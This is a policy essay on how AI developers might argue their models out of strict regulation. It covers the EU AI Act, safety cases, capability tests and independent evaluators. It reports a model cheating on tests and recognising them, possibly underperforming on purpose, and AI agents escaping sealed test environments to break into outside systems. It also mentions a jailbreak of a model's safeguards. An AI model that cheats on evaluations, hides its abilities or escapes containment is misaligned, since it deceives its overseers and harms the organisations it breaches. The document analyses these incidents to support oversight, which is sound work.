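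The test also gets easier to pass as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change over time. A new model that would have been among the best two years ago might now qualify for relief, although it could do just as much damage. This is partly reasonable, because a weaker model adds little danger if stronger ones are already in wide use. But the exempted provider, unlike the stronger models' providers, doesn't have to guard against misuse, so someone blocked from misusing the leading models could turn to the weaker one.

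A provider might instead concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The guidelines make this difficult. The provider can't rely on existing or planned safeguards, because the Commission considers that the risk remains despite them and that the provider must keep managing it. The guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed.

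### The evidence and the decision

The provider should include whatever it knows about the model's abilities, as actual or forecast benchmark results. A forecast may come from a scaling analysis, in which the developer trains several smaller versions, measures how their scores rise with computing power, and extends the curve to the full-sized model. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to describe the model's architecture and size, its training data and methods, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the tools it is likely to use.

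None of the listed items is a test for a specific dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, because the standard is based on general capability. As a result, a provider could address every item without anyone having checked for the harms the Act is meant to prevent.

The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. If it intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must give the provider a draft of the decision, access to the file and a chance to respond. The final decision must include reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of these steps.

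The strict duties apply from when the model first meets the condition, and they continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider. A slow decision costs the provider money but doesn't leave the public with an unregulated model. Zoox, by contrast, kept its robotaxis on the road while NHTSA considered its exemption request.

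An acceptance has no expiry date. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that its information was seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse the decision.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk, even after accepting a provider's arguments for an exemption. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel gives outsiders a formal way to challenge an exemption, which the American rules on weakened pathogens lack.

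A provider whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so it can't repeat its case or submit evidence it forgot to send. Article 52 doesn't offer this reassessment to a provider that notified the Commission itself and lost. This is hard on a company that had to argue from forecasts before training, because the article includes no clear way to submit the actual results if the finished model turns out much weaker than the Commission expected.

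### A large model trained for one subject

A company might use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that only transcribes speech. Under the guidelines, a similar model trained with 10²⁴ operations isn't general-purpose, because it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The same reasoning should apply to the larger model. The company would then have no duty to notify anyone under Article 52, and nobody would check its conclusion unless the Commission asked. For very narrow models, the EU therefore relies on the company's own judgment, much as the California drafts did.

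Now suppose the company uses the same amount of computing to train a model on statutes, judgments and contracts in all 24 official EU languages. The model can also summarise news, answer ordinary questions and write simple programs, so it probably counts as general-purpose. The company has to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model is far less capable than the leading models.

The company's best evidence would be poor results on general tests of science, programming and reasoning, alongside the leading models' results on the same tests. If training hasn't finished, the company could submit a forecast of its results based on smaller versions of the model. A breakdown of the training data would help explain why the model is weak outside law. The company would have more trouble if the model beat every competitor at legal work, because the guidelines don't say whether leading in one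 subject is enough to make a model one of the most advanced.

The company couldn't rely on having trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, or on a filter that blocks harmful answers, because both are safeguards. A promise to sell only to law firms would probably fail for the same reason, since it limits who uses the model and not what the model can do.

The company could, however, point out that it left chemistry and virology out of the training data. The guidelines list data selection among the facts that bear on capability. If a model never learned virology, someone who strips out its refusals gains nothing useful, unlike with a model that learned the subject but declines to discuss it. Even so, this evidence covers only the model as trained, and a customer could later train it further on virology papers.

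The EU's test has the same weakness as SB 1047's comparison of benchmark scores, because a model that is good only at virology can do badly in general and still be dangerous. Slaughter and May note that the Commission can't designate a model as a systemic risk if it is too narrow to count as general-purpose. The firm says that models specialised in biological research or in finding software vulnerabilities, for example, could be very risky.

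### Why nobody is known to have tried

The Commission has been able to rule on these arguments since August 2, 2025. As of December 2026, no provider was publicly known to have submitted any.

A provider may have privately argued a model out of the strictest duties. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but doesn't require it to publish the arguments it receives or its reasons for accepting them. A successful applicant's model would not be on the list, so outsiders would have no chance to criticise the evidence, whereas they were able to do so with Boeing's petition.

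Providers also have little to gain, because the duties continue during the review. By the time the Commission accepts an argument, the provider may already have done most of the expensive testing. The provider would also have to give the Commission evidence that its model is well behind its competitors' models, which probably contradicts what its sales staff tell customers.

A provider that wants easier dealings with the Commission can instead sign the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's duties. The Commission then focuses on whether the provider follows the Code, while companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed,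 and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing doesn't exempt a provider from the Act's duties, and under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### When the company decides for itself

The Act has another set of strict rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include finished products built on a model. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the sensitive uses listed in an annex include recruitment, credit checks, life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration.

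Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts a system that has a listed use but poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must do one of four jobs: carry out a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment that the exemption applies before putting the system on the market, and hand it over if a national authority asks.

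A program that converts job applications into a standard format would probably qualify, because the task is narrow and procedural, but it would not qualify if it also scored the applicants' personalities, because that is profiling.

A company might try to get round this by selling the scoring program as several small components that each do something trivial. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, as quoted by Slaughter and May, counter this by stating that "split architectures are assessed as a whole". The law firm still finds it unclear where one system ends and the next begins. A provider that treats a harmless component as a separate system may believe in good faith that the exception applies.

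Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The guidelines were still a draft as of September 2026.

| | Large general-purpose model, Article 52(2) | System with a listed use, Article 6(3) |
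|---|---|---|
| What the company claims | The model is not among the most advanced, or otherwise presents no systemic risk | The system does only a limited job and poses no significant risk |
| Who decides first | The Commission | The company |
| When officials see the evidence | With the notification | After release, if they ask |
| Strict duties in the meantime | Apply | Do not apply |

### Deciding first or checking later

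Under Article 6(3), as with Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, the authority has to find problems after the product is in use. This is cheaper than checking beforehand, but it lets more mistakes through.

Suppose 1,000 companies claim an exemption and 50 of them are wrong. An authority that reviews every claim in advance and recognises nine out of ten bad ones lets five through. If it instead inspects 100 systems at random after release, with the same skill, it will find four or five of the 50 and leave about 45 in use. But it does a tenth of the work, and companies don't have to wait for a review before release.

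Reviewing every claim also means wrongly rejecting more good ones. If the authority wrongly rejects one good claim in 20, a full review would subject about 48 harmless systems to unnecessary duties, compared with about five under 100 inspections.

The Act's division between the two approaches is sensible, given how many claims there are of each kind and how much damage a bad one can do. If a company wrongly claims the exception for a recruitment program, the program may treat thousands of applicants unfairly. That is serious, but an authority can order the company to stop, and some applicants can be reconsidered. If a frontier model helps someone cause an epidemic, a later inspection comes too late. There are also far fewer companies training models above 10²⁵ operations than companies selling software for recruitment or credit checks, so the Commission can read each of their arguments.

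An authority that checks companies' claims later is more likely to find mistaken ones if it chooses which to check, for instance by following up complaints. Relying on complaints works less well when the people harmed can't see the problem. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that a program was involved, let alone that its maker decided it was not high-risk.

Although the Commission decides first, it could accept a provider's benchmark results without running a single test. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several campaign groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including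 what companies report about their computing and their evaluation results. An Article 52(2) argument would mainly depend on these two kinds of evidence.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand documents, access a model for testing, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

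The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Some requests concerned security, testing by outside experts and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their stricter duties.

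The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

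Her last remark matters for any exemption that rests on the provider's own account, because a company can't accurately report behaviour it hasn't noticed. An exempted provider would also no longer have to report serious incidents, since that duty applies only to models with systemic risk. It would still have to tell the Commission if the facts behind its exemption changed substantially. An escape might well count as such a change, but the provider would be the first to judge whether it did.

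On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agent escapes that month or in January, according to unnamed sources (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Act exempts some research activities, but the sources said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

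## What an AI developer could submit and how a regulator could check it

This example uses a hypothetical law that requires developers of large AI models to guard them against theft and misuse, but exempts a developer that shows with reasonable certainty that its model cannot cause mass casualties. What the developer must show comes from the early drafts of SB 1047. The procedure comes from the EU's Article 52, under which officials decide whether to grant the exemption and the developer must comply in the meantime. The applicant is a hypothetical company whose chatbot is clearly weaker than the leading models. It has a reasonable chance of succeeding, but a developer at the frontier probably does not, because recent tests of frontier models could not establish what the models are unable to do.

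### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for an AI system's safety into four types, and illustrates each with a reason to think a robber won't steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant. In a control argument, which relies on safeguards, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber does not steal. In a deference argument, the head of the security service says the diamond is secure. For AI, deference would mean accepting the word of a credible AI adviser, and in 2024 no AI system was close to credible enough.

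Only the inability argument resembles a claim that harm is impossible. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and relies on measures such as monitoring or isolation to prevent it. Such measures don't make the model incapable of harm, and AMEC refused to count good tanks and ventilation under Seveso III for much the same reason. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer also accepts that the model could do harm but relies on it not to, as Boeing relied on pilots to switch off the anti-ice system.

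Developers can easily blur this boundary. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a claim that a system is not capable of causing serious harm, "regardless of how it is modified or used". It places this alongside the claim that safety training makes the model refuse dangerous requests in the scenarios tested. Refusals are a safeguard that someone can train away, so evidence of refusals can't support a claim that covers every modification, and the applicant should leave that evidence out.

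### Stating the claim

Google DeepMind has published an inability case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and described the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, but could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming.

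DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether the "model" included the tools and long-term memory that people attach to it. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", which could have meant a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

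A regulator should send back such a vague claim. The applicant might instead claim that for the next 12 months, nobody who spends up to $1 million modifying this version of its model could use it to kill 1,000 or more people in one incident, unless they could have done so without the model.

The last condition is necessary because almost any useful reference work could give a killer some help. The time limit is needed because people keep building better tools for existing models. The spending limit makes the claim testable, but it leaves out governments with larger budgets, and the regulator would have to decide whether to accept that gap. EPA made a similar choice when it required claims about waste wells to cover only 10,000 years.

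### Testing for a missing ability

DeepMind first claimed that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the setting it is running in. DeepMind then used tests on substitute tasks to argue that Gemini did not have both.

The test results matter only if the first step is right, so the reviewers looked for disasters that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single change got past ordinary checks.

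These examples are good evidence against DeepMind's first step, although Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. They are weaker evidence against a claim about mass casualties, since neither was a mass-casualty event. But they show that a reviewer can challenge an inability case without disputing any test results, by finding a route to the harm that doesn't require the missing ability. If the applicant argues that its model can't give the laboratory help that a group would need to make a biological weapon, a reviewer should ask whether the group could make the weapon without that help.

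The second step also has a weakness, because a tester may fail to draw out everything a model can do. Suppose the model solves a dangerous problem once in every 200 attempts on average. Even a careful tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 22 percent chance of seeing no successes. A group that makes 1,000 attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success, though it would also have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

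Users also find methods that testers miss. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi argued that no testing team can draw out a model's abilities as fully as the internet will after release, so developers should leave a safety margin when they set thresholds. An applicant would therefore need to have experts fine-tune the model, give it tools and allow it many attempts, then show that it still falls well short of the threshold.

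The tests also have to predict what happens outside the laboratory. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to be sure results mean much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said results become less accurate as testing moves from a single model to a system with more parts and then to groups of agents.

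### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks. METR uses a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task, and METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. The time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

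| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work.

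A regulator judging an inability argument would want a bounding analysis that uses the treatment least favourable to the applicant. That is probably the last row, since a model that finds a way round a test has still shown an ability. But 270 hours is beyond the range where the tests are reliable, so the result does not give a useful upper limit on what the model can do.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had supplied and partly on the assumption that the new model isn't far ahead of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, and a regulator could reasonably use it to decide what to test next, but it doesn't establish with reasonable certainty that the model lacks an ability.

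### When a model recognises a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test might perform below its ability, so failing the test is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task.

Suppose a model with a dangerous ability fails a certain test 10 percent of the time when it tries to pass, while a model without the ability always fails. An assessor who starts at even odds and sees a model fail should be 91 percent sure that it lacks the ability. If there is also a 30 percent chance that a capable model would recognise the test and fail on purpose, a capable model would fail 37 percent of the time, and the assessor's confidence should drop to 73 percent. If a model that fails on purpose once does so every time, repeating the test can raise that confidence to no more than 77 percent,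 even after hundreds of failures.

The 30 percent is a guess, and nobody has a good way to measure it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried a similar way of weighing its evidence, asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the two people who did this found the exercise valuable but could not use the results directly.

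METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because OpenAI had noticed the behaviour and reported it. If later models showed much less of it, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. It said the usual pre-release tests can't show whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A clean test report could therefore mean that a model is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol or that it is better at hiding problems.

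### The reviewer's challenge

The regulator should ask for much more than test scores. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The regulator should also require the developer to pre-register its tests and report every run.

This kind of review can find that an argument fails even if its conclusion is true. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR did not have to show that the risk was high. The hypothetical law places the burden of proof on the applicant, so a regulator could refuse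 an exemption on the same finding.

Reviewers use the term "defeater" for a reason that would undermine part of a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a revised version of DeepMind's safety case that relies mainly on safeguards, and lists several defeaters that remain open. A model might use strategies that no human would, so comparing it with skilled people could understate the risk. Tools, memory and accumulated context might also let it act stealthily in ways the tested model could not. Many of the defeaters would invalidate a safety case that relied only on the model's inability to cause harm, but they matter less when the case relies mainly on safeguards. The paper finds strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether.

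The applicant with the weaker chatbot can answer some of these points. The regulator could appoint a team, give it the model and $1 million, and ask it to add the dangerous ability by fine-tuning or connecting tools. The team's failure would be useful evidence, though another team might have succeeded.

A comparison with other models, as in SB 1047 and the EU's test, would be more convincing. If anyone can download several models that are more capable than the applicant's, the applicant's model adds little danger. A reviewer can check whether they are more capable by running all the models on the same tests. As in the EU, though, the exemption would become easier to get as the other models became more dangerous.

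### Conditions and revocation

If the regulator grants the exemption, it should turn the assumptions behind the tests into conditions, as EPA did with the injection rate at Romulus. The exemption would cover the tested version with a listed set of tools and expire after 12 months. The applicant would have to report incidents and ask the regulator before training the model further or connecting it to anything new. The regulator could limit the number of customers at first and allow more later, as NHTSA is doing with Zoox.

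Like the exclusion of a weakened pathogen, the exemption should end if anyone makes the model more dangerous. It should also end if new tools, including other companies' tools, make the model more dangerous without changing it.

If the regulator revoked the exemption, the applicant would again have to guard the model against theft and misuse, but this wouldn't recover a copy stolen while the exemption was in force. Revocation would accomplish almost nothing if the applicant had already published the model's weights. The regulator could allow for this by requiring a larger margin at the start, for instance by giving its team $10 million instead of $1 million. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model within a day, so it needs a smaller margin.

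### Which models can still use the argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would probably rely on showing that a system lacked dangerous capabilities, because the methods for doing so were relatively well established. It also predicted that this argument would stop working as more capable systems eventually crossed dangerous thresholds.

OpenAI has reached that point in two areas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None of them reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI could still make an inability argument there. But the hypothetical law is about mass casualties, and one plausible route to them is enough to defeat the application. Treating a model as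 High is partly a precaution, so it doesn't prove that Luna could help someone make a weapon, but a company that takes this precaution can't justifiably claim to be reasonably certain that Luna couldn't.

Developers can still make inability arguments for models that are well behind the leaders and for narrow models trained on harmless subjects. These arguments don't have to be expensive. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers of such models, starts with cheap preliminary tests.

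### What the July 2026 incidents say about containment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has also disclosed cases in which Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and then got into outside organisations' real systems.

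A developer that says its tests run in a sealed environment is making a control argument about its own laboratory. The companies presumably believed what they said about their environments, just as RIES believed it had found every old borehole near its wells. Such beliefs can be wrong, and a developer may learn this only after containment fails, so a regulator should have someone independent check the test environment before a dangerous test begins.

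The month before, METR had called OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal systems a positive sign. METR was praising the company's ability to notice misbehaviour rather than prevent it. Both abilities matter for an exemption, because a company that notices an escape can report it, but by then the agents have already harmed the people whose systems they entered.

The incidents are also a reason why the hypothetical law should require full protection until the regulator has ruled, including during internal use. Otherwise, a developer that expects its model to be harmless might take few precautions while testing whether it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles risks under Californian and EU law, covers models it has released but covers those it uses internally only "in some cases".

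### Who picks the checker

No one outside the companies yet has the access and authority that the hypothetical law would require for checking an application. By December 2026, several partial arrangements were in use or had been promised.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. In April 2026 it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and experts took six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats them across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. In June, President Trump ordered a system for the US government to examine frontier models before release, but it is also voluntary, as Crowell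 & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

Private evaluators have often worked under terms the developer sets. For its study of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on unpublished information, so METR warned readers not to treat the study as robust formal oversight.

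Anthropic has since offered much better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six team members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover.

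Anthropic compared METR's access to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits the access but not the authority, because regulators send examiners to banks, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

Redactions can also leave outsiders with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the details would be commercially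 harmful and could help other companies speed up as well, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Those are fair reasons to withhold evidence from the public, but not from a regulator, who could read the full version in confidence.

The evaluators also differ in how much they depend on the companies. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The experiment in Gujarat supports this argument, since auditors there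 reported far more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, and Transluce's lasts six weeks.

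Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed agreed that the terms were a retreat. They may hold a grudge, but the published terms support their criticism about access.

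Apollo's assignment also shows how far frontier developers have moved from arguing that their models are unable to cause harm. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three claims are about trustworthiness and the fourth is about control.

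Under the White House accord of September 29, outside auditors are to assess whether internal controls work at each of the six companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. A committee of each company's board is to review the auditors' reports and enforce repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

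| Check | Who picks the checker | What the checker may see | What it can do if it objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | The checker is a government body, but it depends on the developer for access | For GPT-5.5, the model and its safeguards, without a proper test of the final version | Tell the developer and the public |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, with three exceptions | Publish, subject to limited redactions |
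| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Publish if Anthropic approves |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Material agreed for each project | Varies, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Not yet settled in public | Report to a committee of the company's board |

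The published terms don't let any of these checkers stop a release. The EU's AI Office has more power because it can demand access to a model and order corrections, but its evaluation unit is small. A regulator under the hypothetical law could combine the two approaches by choosing an evaluator such as METR, paying it from a common fund and making the decision itself.

### Proof of safety or a limit on risk

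Some people want to go further than an exemption and require every frontier developer to prove that its model is safe before releasing it, or even before training it. Their best argument is that the developer holds nearly all the evidence while the public bears much of the risk. If the regulator had to prove the model unsafe instead, the model would go ahead whenever the evidence was inconclusive. The idea is not new, since nuclear power and other dangerous industries already use safety cases.

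No frontier developer could prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a disaster. Critics say the requirement would therefore amount to a ban, which would be true if developers needed this proof to release any model. But under the hypothetical law, as under the early drafts of SB 1047, a developer without the proof only has to take the ordinary precautions.

Supporters of safety cases don't usually ask developers to prove that harm is impossible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". This definition allows some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

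Critics also complain that strict rules protect large companies from competition. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them a "moat". This is a serious objection to a licence that every developer must obtain, because OpenAI could afford a $1 million application far more easily than a start-up could. The objection is much weaker against an exemption based on inability, because the companies most likely to qualify are those behind the leaders.

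The main alternative to proving impossibility is a risk threshold, the maximum chance of a specified harm that the regulator will accept. Suppose the regulator accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack killing 1,000 or more people. A developer estimates that five groups a year will seriously attempt such an attack, and that 1 group in 10,000 would succeed only because of the model's help. Without safeguards, the risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, which is too high. The developer passes if its safeguards stop 99 percent of such help, which cuts the risk to 1 in 200,000, but fails if they stop only 90 percent, which leaves the risk at 1 in 20,000.

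This test suits frontier models better than an impossibility test because it gives developers credit for good safeguards and a reason to improve them. But each number in the calculation is hard to support. After AISI defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI would have struggled to justify claiming 99 percent without letting someone test the repaired version. The formula from the collider debate also applies, so the regulator has to add the chance that the whole calculation is wrong.

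Most developers have avoided such probabilities and use capability thresholds instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that list dangerous capabilities to test for and conditions for halting development or release if protections are inadequate. These thresholds are easier to test than a probability, but each company writes the ones it must meet.

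Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before it released a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level and announced that it had "ruled out" the need for the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had meanwhile dropped the original promise. Anthropic answered that it had revised the policy openly in 2024 and that the current version included thresholds for the fourth level, although less detailed ones than it had first promised. The model may have been well below any sensible threshold, but a regulator that relies on capability thresholds should set them itself before it sees the applicant's results.
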